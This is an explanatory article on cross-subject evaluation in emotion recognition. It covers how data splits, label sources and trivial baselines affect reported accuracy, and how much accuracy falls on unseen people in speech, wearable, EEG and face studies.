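# Cross-subject evaluation in affect recognition: why models that work within individuals often fail on new people

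## How emotion recognition models are trained and tested on people

Affect recognition uses machine learning to try to infer what a person feels from signals such as the brain's electrical activity, heartbeat, sweat, voice and face. It is part of affective computing, which aims to build machines that detect and respond to human emotion. Possible uses include music recommenders that follow a listener's mood, wrist-worn stress monitors, and screening for depression. Most of these models are classifiers. Researchers record people in various emotional conditions, label each recording (as "pleasant" or "sad", for example), and train the model to predict the labels. They then test it on data they held back.

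Emotion recognition data come from few people, each of whom contributes thousands of examples, so it matters a great deal which data researchers hold back for testing. They can hold back some seconds of everyone's recordings, the recordings for certain film clips, one day's recordings, or all the data from certain people. The resulting scores are all called accuracy, but they measure different things. Cross-subject evaluation holds back all the data from certain people (a "subject" is a person whose signals are in the dataset), so it tests the model only on people it wasn't trained on.

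### Signals and labels

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, using 14 to 62 electrodes in the common emotion datasets. Before training, researchers often reduce the raw signal to its strength in a few frequency bands. EEG is appealing partly because people can control their faces and voices, and so hide a feeling, more easily than they can control their brain activity. But it has considerable drawbacks. Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, a review of 216 papers, that the signal is noisy, also reflects attention and memory, and varies between people and between two recordings of the same person.

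Other sensors measure the body's response. Stress or surprise makes a person sweat, which lowers skin resistance, and a clip on the thumb measures blood volume, from which heart rate can be calculated. In *DEAP*, Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues (2012) computed 106 measures from bodily signals, including breathing and skin temperature, and 216 from the EEG. Voice models use pitch, loudness and the spectrum of the sound, and face models use video.

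No instrument reads off an emotion directly, so every label is a stand-in, and researchers get it in one of three main ways.

One way to label emotions is to ask participants. After each film clip, they rate their valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how activated they were), often on a scale from 1 to 9 with small cartoon figures as a guide. But two people who both answer "6" may not mean the same thing.

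Speech datasets more often use outside raters, several of whom listen to each recording and pick an emotion from a list. The raters often disagree, so the label is usually decided by vote. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) calculated how many recordings this excludes across six sets of labels from four English databases. On average, 44.6% are dropped if a label needs more than half the votes, and 17.4% if it only needs more votes than any other. The remaining recordings are the clear cases, so a test set built this way is easier than ordinary speech.

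The third way is to assign labels beforehand. The experimenters pick a clip they expect to make people sad, and everyone who watches it gets the label "sad", even if they were bored. This gives clean, balanced classes but ignores what each person felt.

### From a recording to trials and windows

A typical participant wears sensors in a laboratory and watches a series of clips with short rests between them. A trial is one continuous recording under one condition, usually one clip. A session is all the trials from one sitting, and some datasets include several sessions per person, recorded on different days.

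Trials are long and scarce, so researchers cut each one into windows and use each window as one training or test example. Kukhilava and colleagues found window lengths from 1 to 15 seconds in the literature, and neighbouring windows often overlap. Every window gets the label of its whole trial, which is a rough approximation because emotional responses typically last a few seconds, and much of a recording of several minutes may be close to neutral whatever its label.

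Windowing also makes datasets look much larger than they are. DEAP, the dataset that Koelstra and colleagues published, has 32 people who each watched 40 one-minute videos, which gives 1,280 trials or 76,800 one-second windows. For testing how well a model works on new people, the relevant sample size is still 32.

### Six datasets

Most of the evidence on cross-subject evaluation comes from a few public datasets, which differ as much in the source of their labels as in their signals.

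DEAP contains EEG and body signals from 32 participants, and face video for 22 of them. The labels are the participants' own ratings of each music video they watched.

SEED is an EEG dataset from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to the university's description, BCMI's *Stimuli and Experiment*, 15 people watched a set of 15 Chinese film clips three times, roughly a week apart. Each clip lasts about four minutes and has a fixed label of positive, neutral or negative.

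*A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FACED, which contains EEG recordings from 123 people who watched 28 clips covering nine emotions, four of them positive. The participants also rated their feelings, but the standard classification tasks use the clip's category as the label.

The WESAD data come from wearable sensors instead of scalp electrodes. Fifteen people wore a chest strap and a wristband while they rested, watched funny clips, and went through a stress test with public speaking and mental arithmetic. Each stretch of data is labeled with the part of the protocol the person was in.

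For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) recorded video and audio of 24 professional actors speaking and singing two neutral sentences while acting out different emotions. Each recording's label is the emotion the actor was told to express, and 247 outside raters then checked whether that emotion came across.

DAIC-WOZ holds 189 interviews in which people talk to an animated interviewer that a hidden human operator controls. The label is each person's score on a depression questionnaire, so it describes the person and stays the same for the whole interview. In the other five datasets, the label varies within each person.

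### Where to cut

Each window belongs to a trial, each trial to a session, and each session to a person. A dataset can be split into training and test data at any of these levels. $S_{train}$ and $S_{test}$ are the sets of subjects who supply the training and test windows, and $J$ and $T$ with the same subscripts are the corresponding sets of sessions and trials. Sessions and trials are specific to each person, so two people who watch the same clip produce two trials.

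A toy dataset might contain three people, A, B and C, who each watch the same four clips, two pleasant and two unpleasant. They watch one of each kind on a Monday and the other two a week later. Each viewing is one trial and gives ten windows, which makes 40 windows per person and 120 in all.

The pooled-window split ignores which subject and trial each window came from. It pools all 120 windows and randomly draws, say, 96 for training and 24 for testing. No window is in both sets, but in practice $S_{train} \cap S_{test} \neq \emptyset$ and $T_{train} \cap T_{test} \neq \emptyset$. On average, about seven of the nine other windows from a test window's trial will be in the training set. This overlap inflates the score, which measures how well the model labels the missing seconds of recordings it has mostly seen, a task with little practical use. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LibEER*,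 a benchmark for EEG emotion models, call a split invalid if it puts windows from one trial in both sets.

Leave-one-trial-out works on one person at a time. For person $i$, with trials $T_i$, each trial $t$ takes a turn as the test set:

$$S_{train} = S_{test} = \{i\}, \qquad T_{test} = \{t\}, \qquad T_{train} = T_i \setminus \{t\}.$$

In the toy dataset, each model trains on 30 windows from three of one person's trials and is tested on the 10 windows from the fourth. Three people with four trials each give twelve models. This split tests whether a model built for one user can classify that user's response to a new clip, so it suits a product that each customer trains on their own data.

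Someone with a model trained on their own data will also want it to work next week. Leave-one-session-out evaluation tests this by keeping the person the same but using different sessions for training and testing ($J_{train} \cap J_{test} = \emptyset$). A's model trains on 20 windows from one Monday and is tested on 20 from the other, then the two Mondays swap roles. Doing this for every participant gives six models. Kukhilava and colleagues rate this as harder than leaving out a trial, because EEG drifts from day to day with sleep and other changes in the body. The test is easier on SEED because, as *Self supervised learning based emotion recognition using physiological signals* notes, participants saw the same 15 clips in all three sessions, so the model has already trained on this person's response to every clip in the held-out session.

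Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) cuts at the level of the person. With $S$ as the set of all subjects, each subject $i$ is the test person once:

$$S_{test} = \{i\}, \qquad S_{train} = S \setminus \{i\}.$$

In a LOSO split, no person appears in both the training and test sets, so no session or trial does either. The model for C is trained on 80 windows from A and B and tested on C's 40, and covering all three people takes three models. LOSO tests whether a device would work for a new person without training on their data, but only in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and usually the same clips. In the toy example, all four clips appear in both the training and test sets of every split.

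LOSO takes a lot of computation when there are many people and the model is slow to train. Leave-several-subjects-out keeps the rule $S_{train} \cap S_{test} = \emptyset$ but puts $k$ people in the test set at once, so it needs fewer models, each trained on less data. The toy dataset is too small for this, since holding out B and C leaves only A to learn from. It suits FACED, where Chen and colleagues divided the 123 people into ten groups, nine of 12 and one of 15, and used each group as the test set once. A variant that needs even less computation uses a single fixed test group. *STHMA*, which presents a new EEG model, uses the first 80 people in FACED for training, the next 20 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and the last 23 for testing. A fixed group has to be large to give a reliable score. Kukhilava and colleagues cite a DEAP study that held out only two of 32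 people, so its score depends heavily on which two were chosen.

| Split | Same people on both sides? | Same sessions? | Same trials? | Toy dataset: models | Windows per model (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled-window | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 96 / 24 |
| Leave-one-trial-out | yes | yes | no | 12 | 30 / 10 |
| Leave-one-session-out | yes | no | no | 6 | 20 / 20 |
| Leave-one-subject-out | no | no | no | 3 | 80 / 40 |
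| Leave-two-subjects-out | no | no | no | 3 | 40 / 80 |

Some evaluations are hybrids, and spotting them takes a close reading of the methods section. For their "intra-subject" test, Chen and colleagues trained on 90% of the data from each of a person's clips and tested on the remaining 10%. Each model covers one person, as in within-subject evaluation, but every test window comes from a trial the model has already trained on. This makes it a pooled-window split within one person, so its score isn't directly comparable with one from leave-one-trial-out evaluation.

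### The same name for different splits

None of this would cause much trouble if the names were stable. They are not, and the two commonest terms are the worst affected.

| Work | "Subject-dependent" | "Subject-independent" |
|---|---|---|
| Kukhilava and colleagues | one person's own trials or sessions | people the model has not seen |
| Liu and colleagues | one person's own trials | pooled-window split |
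| Wang and colleagues | pooled-window split | people the model has not seen |
| Li and colleagues | pooled-window split | people the model has not seen |
| *MedMamba* | pooled-window split | people the model has not seen |

The third row refers to *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which defines "subject-dependent" by $S_{train} \cap S_{test} \neq \emptyset$ after a random draw from everyone's windows. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares four authors with that paper, uses the same definition. So does *MedMamba* (2026), a paper on medical time series from outside that group, which defends such a split as useful where a device measures the same individual repeatedly. That defence is weak because each repeated measurement is a new recording, and only a split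 by trial or by session imitates that.

Liu and colleagues use "cross-subject" for tests on unseen people because "subject-independent" had become ambiguous. They define "subject-independent" as a random split of mixed windows, but acknowledge that other papers usually implement it as leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation. Their definition of "cross-subject" also treats different sessions from one person as if they came from different people. This causes no problem for SEED, where they use only the first session in the cross-subject task. For SEED-V, a sister dataset, they use all three sessions, so if the rule applies literally there, one person could be in both the training and test sets.

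Abbreviations can be ambiguous too, since LOSO can mean either "leave-one-subject-out" or "leave-one-session-out". In 19.1% of the experiments that Kukhilava and colleagues reviewed, the description was too incomplete to determine the split. The safest terms describe the split: pooled-window, within-subject (one person's own data, with whole trials or sessions held out) and cross-subject (unseen people).

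### Scores and what they are worth

Accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right. In the EEG review, 98.8% of experiments report it, while 21.9% report any form of the F1 score. Accuracy can be very misleading on its own because emotion datasets seldom have equal numbers of examples in each class. A rule that ignores the signal and always predicts the most common class will have an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test examples. A model's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with this trivial baseline.

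The baseline accuracy on DEAP depends on where the ratings are split. Participants rated valence from 1 to 9, and researchers usually turn the ratings into two classes, low and high. If ratings up to 5 count as low, always answering "high" is right 56.5% of the time. If only ratings up to 4 count as low, it is right 72.2% of the time. Kukhilava and colleagues counted more than 30 publications that used the first cut-off and more than 10 that used the second, with seven different definitions in all, so two DEAP papers that both report 70% accuracy may have found quite different things.

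Two other scores correct for this by treating every class alike, however rare it is. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the examples of $c$ the model recognised, $FN_c$ those it missed, and $FP_c$ the examples of other classes it wrongly called $c$. Then

$$\text{recall}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c}, \qquad F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}.$$

Unweighted average recall (UAR), which is common in speech research, is the mean recall across all classes. Macro F1 is the mean F1 score across all classes. The rule that always answers "high" has a recall of 1 for the "high" class and 0 for the other, so its UAR is 50% at either cut-off. Its macro F1 is 0.36 at the first cut-off and 0.42 at the second, which is a much smaller change than in its accuracy.

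F1 scores that aren't labelled "macro" need careful interpretation. For two-class problems, Kukhilava and colleagues compute F1 only for the "high" class, so a model that always answers "high" scores 0.84 at the lower cut-off.

The same correction works with more classes. RAVDESS has 1,440 speech files in eight emotions. Each emotion has 192 files except neutral, which has only 96, according to *Stacked convolutional neural network for emotion recognition using multi feature speech analysis*. A model that never recognises neutral speech loses 6.7 points of accuracy but 12.5 points of UAR.

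In the original DEAP experiment, accuracy and macro F1 gave conflicting results. Koelstra and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each participant and tested it by leaving out one video at a time. For arousal, the EEG classifier reached 62.0% accuracy, below the 64.4% achieved by always choosing the participant's more common class. But its macro F1 was 0.583, compared with 0.389 for that baseline, so it had learned something real, if modest, about both classes.

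On average, 59% of a participant's videos fell in the high-arousal class, so always answering "high" for everyone would get 59%. The other five or so points of the 64.4% come from knowing which way each individual's ratings lean. A within-subject model can learn this from the training labels without using the signals, but a cross-subject model has no labels from the new person. The trivial baselines for the two kinds of test therefore differ, even on identical data.

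The baseline also has to use the same splits as the model. In the toy dataset, when leave-one-trial-out holds back a pleasant trial, one pleasant and two unpleasant trials remain for training. The majority rule therefore predicts "unpleasant" and gets the test trial wrong. The rule is wrong in all twelve rounds for the same reason, so it scores 0%, although one would expect 50% because half the trials are pleasant. Koelstra and colleagues computed their baselines from each participant's full set of ratings, and noted that this made the figures slightly too high.

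## How far accuracy falls on people the model has not seen

The most direct way to measure how far accuracy falls on new people is to test the same model once on people who also supplied training data and once on people who didn't, changing nothing else. Few papers do this. Most run only one of the two tests, and which one varies. In their review of EEG papers, Kukhilava and colleagues found that 35.7% of experiments trained and tested on the same person and 45.2% tested on new people, while the rest gave too little detail to tell. Comparing the average scores of the two groups would reveal little, because the papers also differ in their models, rating cut-offs and filtering. The useful evidence comes from studies that ran both tests.

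### Speech

For speech, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven model configurations from five published papers twice each on three sets of acted speech: RAVDESS (24 actors), EMO-DB (535 German clips from 10 speakers) and SAVEE (480 clips from four speakers). In one run they followed common practice and split the clips at random, so the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data. In the other they kept the test speakers out of training (four at a time on RAVDESS, one at a time on the smaller sets), chose separate speakers for validation, and rescaled the features using averages from the training speakers only.

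The seven configurations cover the usual designs: convolutional networks, which scan the sound's features with small learned filters; recurrent networks such as LSTMs and GRUs, which process them in order; and transformers, which weigh each part of the input against the others. One configuration adds a small classifier to a frozen copy of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled recordings, so emotion training adjusts only the classifier.

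Each cell below gives accuracy in percent on the random split, then on new speakers.

| Configuration | Altered copies of clips in the random split? | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | no | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Spectrogram transformer | no | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| Recurrent network with attention | no | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
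| EmoFormer (convolution and transformer) | yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Convolutional network with GRU | yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

Accuracy fell in all 21 cases, by 6.9 to 63.1 points and by 34 on average. The losses are largest on SAVEE, where only two of the four speakers are left for training after one is held out for testing and another for validation. The plain convolutional network's UAR there is 21%, not far above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven emotions. The random split also gives a misleading ranking of the models. EmoFormer beats frozen wav2vec 2.0 on RAVDESS and SAVEE when the test speakers also appear in the training data, but trails it by 16 and 29 points when they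 are new.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers. This claim is stronger than their data support, because the two runs differ in more than their speakers. In the original papers, four of the seven configurations used extra examples, made before the data were split by adding noise to each clip, shifting its pitch or stretching it in time. The audit's random-split run used the same procedure, so a test clip could have altered versions of itself in the training set. In the run with new speakers, only the training clips were altered. For these four configurations, the drop therefore combines the loss of familiar voices with the loss of near-duplicates.

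On every dataset in the table, all four configurations with altered copies lost more accuracy than any of the three without them. The average loss is 46 points with copies and 18 without. Copying alone may not explain the 28-point difference, because the two groups also differ in architecture and three of the four configurations with copies are close relatives. But the difference is reason to suspect that much of the headline drop has little to do with who is speaking.

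Baah-Mensah and Owusu also ran EmoFormer on a fourth dataset, EARS, to show that the collapse isn't limited to datasets with few speakers. EARS has 107 speakers, and accuracy still fell from 80.4% to 49.6%. But they used 749 clips, or seven per speaker for seven emotions. If each speaker supplied one clip per emotion, the only training examples with the same voice and emotion as a test clip are altered copies of that clip. Recognizing the voice alone wouldn't reveal the label. So the 31-point drop probably has more to do with those copies than with new speakers.

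Frozen wav2vec 2.0 loses the smallest share of its accuracy on new speakers. It keeps 92.9% of its random-split accuracy on EMO-DB, 83.5% on RAVDESS and 69.6% on SAVEE, and it is the most accurate model on new speakers in all three. The lack of altered copies can't fully explain this, because the other two configurations without them lost a larger share. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that pretraining taught the model to represent sounds and words in a way that drops individual vocal traits. Another possible reason is that a small classifier on fixed features has less capacity to memorise voices. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested only one configuration of this kind, which isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

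A small drop can reflect low accuracy on familiar speakers. The spectrogram transformer lost only 8 points on EMO-DB, but it had reached just 61.7% with familiar speakers. The gap also depends on how hard the task is. When the audit cut EMO-DB to four emotions, the transformer's gap shrank from 8 points to 3 and the recurrent network's from 19 to 7.

### Wearable sensors

In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) made the same kind of comparison on WESAD, the 15-person stress dataset. They cut the chest strap's recordings into one-second windows and trained a small transformer on one signal at a time to distinguish neutral, stress and amusement. They used LOSO to test on new people. To test on people the model had already seen, they split everyone's recordings in time order, training on roughly the first 80% and testing on the last 20%.

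| Signal | New people: accuracy | New people: recall | Familiar people: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (electrical) | 83.0% | 0.663 | 99.94% |
| Movement, axis 3 | 80.0% | 0.640 | 99.83% |
| Movement, axis 1 | 79.0% | 0.630 | 99.86% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% | 0.580 | 99.95% |
| Movement, axis 2 | 75.0% | 0.590 | 99.73% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 0.540 | 99.95% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% | 0.440 | 99.91% |
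| Skin temperature | 55.0% | 0.341 | 99.93% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 0.553 | 99.9% |

Accuracy falls by an average of 28 points on new people. With skin temperature, it falls by 45 points, from nearly 100% to 55%. Even that drop understates the problem, because 55% is what one would expect from a model that nearly always predicts the most common label. Recall was 0.341, which is about chance for three classes, so the model learned nothing about temperature that carried over to new people.

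Individual physiology is only one possible explanation for this drop, as Oliver and Dakshit acknowledge. WESAD has one sitting per person and one stretch of each condition, so the training and test windows for "stress" come from the same few minutes of the same stress test. A model could do well by recognising that stretch of recording from the way the strap sat that day, the person's posture, or a slow drift in temperature, without learning how the person responds to stress in general.

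Oliver and Dakshit also rescaled the signals differently in the two tests. In the test on familiar people, they used each person's own average and spread. In LOSO they used the average and spread of the training group, so the rescaled signal of someone with naturally warm skin stays unusually high throughout the recording. This difference may account for some of the 28-point drop, and it could be corrected with unlabeled recordings from the new person.

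A side experiment in the same study adds to the doubt about the near-perfect scores. It tested models trained on familiar people on a different signal, without retraining. A model trained on the heart's electrical activity classified windows of skin temperature with a macro F1 of 0.92, and every pairing among heart, skin conductance, breathing, temperature and muscle activity scored 0.92 or 0.93. One-second windows of heart activity and skin temperature look nothing alike, so the physiology of stress seems unlikely to explain such good transfer. The models may have picked up something about the recordings that all the channels share, though the experiment can't identify it.

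The scores on new people may also partly reflect activity rather than stress. The three movement channels ranked second, third and fifth out of eight, ahead of breathing and temperature. Accelerometers record movement, and the stress test had people speaking in public while the other conditions had them resting or watching clips. A model that detects activity would therefore do fairly well on a new person in this laboratory, but less well on someone who is stressed at a desk.

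A second comparison on wearables, *DeepFeature* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 ways of preparing wearable signals for a classifier, first with all windows of signal mixed at random and then with whole people held out. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of another, so 50% is guessing. One dataset covers 29 children aged three to six with special educational needs, who wore wristbands during lessons while a teacher noted whether they seemed happy, sad or neutral. The best method scored 92.4% with the windows mixed but 54.6% on unseen children, and none of the 12 exceeded 57% there.

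On WESAD, the same method's accuracy surprisingly rose, from 73.2% with mixed windows to 80.1% on unseen people, and 11 of the 12 methods improved. If Liu, He and colleagues held out a quarter of the people, as they did with the windows, the test group had about four members, who may have been easy to classify. Their 73.2% is also hard to reconcile with Oliver and Dakshit's 99.9% for familiar people, though the two teams used different features and models. One study is therefore not enough to establish the size of the gap on WESAD.

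### EEG

The EEG evidence comes from two benchmarks in which many models were tested under fixed rules. In LibEER, Liu and colleagues trained on 60% of the data, used 20% to choose the best version of each model, and tested on the remaining 20%. They split each person's trials this way for the within-subject test and split the people for the cross-subject test, so the cross-subject test group on SEED, which has 15 people, is three people.

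The table gives the average accuracy of the 17 models evaluated in both tests, including one support vector machine (a standard older classifier) and 16 neural networks. SEED-IV is a companion dataset to SEED that covers four emotions. MPED has 23 people and seven emotions. In MAHNOB-HCI, about 30 people rated their own responses to film clips.

| Task | Classes | Held-out trials, same person | Unseen people | Drop in points |
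|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 3 | 70.8% | 52.6% | 18.2 |
| SEED-IV | 4 | 46.4% | 37.0% | 9.4 |
| MPED | 7 | 21.3% | 19.3% | 2.0 |
| DEAP, valence | 2 | 55.6% | 52.3% | 3.2 |
| DEAP, arousal | 2 | 62.4% | 47.7% | 14.7 |
| MAHNOB-HCI, arousal | 2 | 66.8% | 54.3% | 12.5 |

On MAHNOB-HCI valence, the models average about 64% on both held-out trials and unseen people. The change in accuracy varies more between individual models. On SEED, the support vector machine fell from 75.1% on held-out trials to 37.1% on unseen people, little better than guessing among three classes, while one network built for transfer between people scored 62.0% on held-out trials and 63.9% on unseen people.

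These drops are much smaller than those for speech and stress, mainly because the starting scores, which come from whole held-out trials, are much lower. On the self-rated datasets, the models end up with almost no advantage over a constant guess. On DEAP valence, 55.6% is about what one gets by always answering "high" at the common cut-off of 5, so accuracy has little room to fall.

Models do seem to lose accuracy on DEAP arousal when tested on new people, but they may not be losing an ability to recognize emotion. The 17 models average 62.4% on held-out trials, below the 64.4% that always guessing each participant's more common answer scored in the original DEAP experiment, so they may have learned little beyond each person's rating habits.

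The 70.8% on SEED, by contrast, is far above the third that guessing would give. But Liu and colleagues used all three SEED sessions for the within-subject test and only the first for the cross-subject test, so the two figures cover different recordings. The results also vary with the random seed, which fixes the data split and the model's starting values. Across five seeds on SEED-IV and MAHNOB-HCI, one network's score varied by about 20 points, and even the steadiest varied by about 10. Averaging over 17 models smooths out some of this variation, but there are still only three test people.

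Cross-subject scores can vary widely with the test procedure, as the benchmark's reruns of the original papers' settings show. On SEED, the original recipe for a network called PR-PL trains on 14 people, tests on the fifteenth, and uses no validation data. In that case, the benchmark's software keeps the best test score the model reaches at any point in training. PR-PL scored 89.2% this way and 56.3% under the benchmark's own rules. Another network, NSAL-DGAT, fell from 90.2% to 64.4%. Part of the difference comes from training on nine people instead of 14. But using the test person's labels to choose which version of the model to report can also inflate the score, even when that person is held out of training.

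Kukhilava and colleagues used their benchmark, EEGain, to test whether common EEG networks can beat a rule that ignores the signal. They ran four networks (TSception, EEGNet, DeepConvNet and ShallowConvNet) with leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation on six datasets. AMIGOS and DREAMER, like DEAP and MAHNOB-HCI, use the participants' own ratings as labels.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy of the four models | Always the commonest training label |
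|---|---|---|
| DEAP, arousal | 53–57% | 59% |
| DEAP, valence | 51–53% | 57% |
| AMIGOS, arousal | 56–60% | 66% |
| AMIGOS, valence | 53–55% | 56% |
| DREAMER, arousal | 46–48% | 52% |
| DREAMER, valence | 60% | 59% |
| MAHNOB-HCI, arousal | 52–54% | 34% |
| MAHNOB-HCI, valence | 53–57% | 55% |
| SEED (3 classes) | 46–55% | 34% |
| SEED-IV (4 classes) | 32–45% | 31% |

In five of the eight self-rated tasks, none of the four networks did as well as always giving the same answer. In two others, the best network beat that baseline by one or two points, but scores for individual people typically spread 6 to 10 points around the average.

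MAHNOB-HCI arousal seems to be the exception, but its 34% baseline is odd. Leaving out a person can flip the training majority, as leaving out a trial did in the toy dataset, and the constant answer is then wrong for that person. The networks' accuracy of 52 to 54% is close to a coin toss. Their F1 scores, between 0.43 and 0.49, are no better than the 0.48 of random answers drawn in proportion to the training labels.

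The networks clearly learned something on SEED and SEED-IV. DeepConvNet reached 55% on SEED against 34% for the constant answer, and 45% on SEED-IV against 31%. LibEER's 52.6% for unseen people on SEED is similar, which is reassuring because the two teams worked so differently. Kukhilava and colleagues' networks may have done better on these datasets because film clips chosen for a strong effect give cleaner labels than self-ratings. Another possible reason is that everyone in SEED watched the same clips, so a model can raise its accuracy by recognising the clip.

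TSception, one of the four networks, was also tested on DEAP with leave-one-trial-out evaluation. It scored 60.7% for arousal and 59.3% for valence when it had trained on data from the same person, and 54% and 51% when it hadn't. The two experiments used slightly different cut-offs and filters, so the drops of 7 and 8 points are approximate. Valence accuracy fell from slightly above to below the 56.5% that always guessing "high" would get.

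### Faces

There is little evidence on how far accuracy falls when models read the facial expressions of new people. The review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) lists identity among the field's open problems, since models may learn a person's features or habitual movements instead of the expression. But researchers more often measure what happens when the whole dataset changes. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026), one model scored 76% on the photo collection it had trained on and 37% on another. The cameras, the labelling and the mix of expressions changed along with the people, so we can't tell how much of the 39-point drop came from new faces.

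*Cross-Patient Evaluation of CNN-Based Facial Expression Recognition for Intubated ICU Patients* (Fathonah, Setyaningsih and colleagues, 2026) is a very small study that compares the same model's accuracy on familiar and new patients. The researchers filmed 10 patients who couldn't speak because of a breathing tube. They took three frames per second from 33 videos of 30 to 60 seconds and sorted the frames into three classes: discomfort, a normal face, and attempts to communicate, such as agreeing or refusing. With a random split of the frames, the best of four networks reached 100% accuracy. Mean accuracy fell to about 45% when they left out one patient at a time.

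The 100% accuracy means very little, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical and the team also made altered copies before splitting the data. The 45% is a poor baseline for the technology too, because about 45% of the frames in the random-split dataset show discomfort, so always answering "discomfort" would do roughly as well. Only three patients supplied examples of attempts to communicate, so leaving one of them out removes a large part of that class. Ten patients seem too few to train such a model, and the random split hid this.

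Some studies combine faces with other signals. CREMA-D, a set of acted audio-visual clips, is a common test for models that combine face and voice. Burenko and Vetrov (2026) found in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* that data leakage had inflated the CREMA-D scores of several published methods. *Hypergraph Multi-Modal Learning for EEG-based Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2025) combines EEG, audio and video from 42 people in conversation. Its model reached 74.0% under LOSO, only 4.25 points below its score for familiar people. The drop was larger with EEG alone, so much of the model's accuracy on new people seems to have come from voice and face.

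Cross-subject scores for faces are also noisy, which matters when a new method claims a gain of a point or two. Cohn and Canavan (2026) studied the detection of action units, the individual muscle movements that make up an expression, on a dataset called BP4D+. They repeatedly split the people into three groups, always testing on people outside the training set. The average F1 varied by ±0.065 depending on the split, and sometimes the ranking of the models changed too. A drop from 100% to 45% is well outside that range, but many published improvements fall within it.

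### Splitting the gap in two

A drop from a pooled-window split to unseen people has two quite different sources, and a third score in the middle can separate them. Let $A_{pool}$ be a model's accuracy when windows from the same trials are on both sides, $A_{trial}$ its accuracy on held-out trials of people it has trained on, and $A_{new}$ its accuracy on unseen people. Then

$$A_{pool} - A_{new} = (A_{pool} - A_{trial}) + (A_{trial} - A_{new}).$$

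The difference $A_{pool} - A_{trial}$ is mostly due to leakage. Both tests use people the model has trained on, but only the pooled test lets it train on other seconds of the test recording. The difference $A_{trial} - A_{new}$ is mostly due to testing on a new person.

The original test of ACRNN, a recurrent EEG network, put windows from the same trial in both the training and test sets. When LibEER repeated that test on DEAP, accuracy was 86.0% for valence and 88.3% for arousal.

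| ACRNN on DEAP | $A_{pool}$ | $A_{trial}$ | $A_{new}$ | Leakage part | New-person part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 86.0% | 53.5% | 51.9% | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Arousal | 88.3% | 61.8% | 44.1% | 26.5 | 17.7 |

Testing on new people accounted for only about 5% of the drop in valence accuracy from 86.0% to 51.9%. Someone who saw only those two accuracies would probably have blamed differences between brains and tried to correct for them. The rest of the drop is counted as leakage, but this split is rough because that share also includes the effects of the original test's longer windows, larger training set and lack of a validation set.

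The drop in accuracy on new people needs to be interpreted against the trivial baseline. ACRNN's drop of 1.6 points for valence doesn't mean that new people are easy to classify, because the model had already failed on familiar people, at 53.5%, and its accuracy had little room to fall. For arousal, a good part of the 17.7-point drop may come from the model no longer being able to use each person's rating habits.

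The middle score is also hard to compare with the cross-subject score, because the model in the usual within-subject test trains on a few trials from one person, while a cross-subject model trains on many trials from many people. The new-person part is therefore the accuracy lost on an unfamiliar person minus the accuracy gained from more training data, and it can be zero or negative, as it was for MAHNOB-HCI valence. It would be cleaner to train on trials from everybody, test on whole trials held out from each person, and compare that score with the score on unseen people, using the same amount of training data for both.

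In speech data, each clip is a separate trial, so a random split of unaltered clips already holds out whole trials from familiar speakers. The three configurations in the speech audit that had no altered copies therefore show the new-person part of the drop almost directly, and it averages 18 points. The 46-point drop in the other four configurations mixes the two parts.

WESAD's 28 points can't be divided this way because each person took the stress test only once, and holding out that trial would leave the model with no example of that person under stress.

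## How people differ in their signals, expression and self-reports

Models lose accuracy on new people partly because of real differences between people, which researchers call inter-subject variability. People can differ in the signals they produce in a given state, in the state that a given signal reflects, and in how they describe the same feeling. A simple model of a single sensor reading helps to separate these differences.

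### Offset and gain

Suppose that a reading $x$, such as heart rate, depends on a person's affective state $e$:

$$x = a + b\,e + \text{noise}.$$

Let $e$ be 0 when the person is calm and 1 when they are stressed. The offset $a$ is then the person's calm reading, and the gain $b$ is how much stress changes it. Both are specific to the person. The noise covers everything else that changes the reading, such as a cough or a loose strap.

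The table gives heart rates in beats per minute for persons A, B and C. A classifier trained only on A would put its cut-off at 67.5, halfway between A's two readings, and label anything higher "stressed".

| Person | Calm | Stressed | Offset $a$ | Gain $b$ | Cut-off at 67.5 | Cut-off at 7.5 above own resting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 60 | +15 | right both times | right both times |
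| B | 80 | 95 | 80 | +15 | always "stressed" | right both times |
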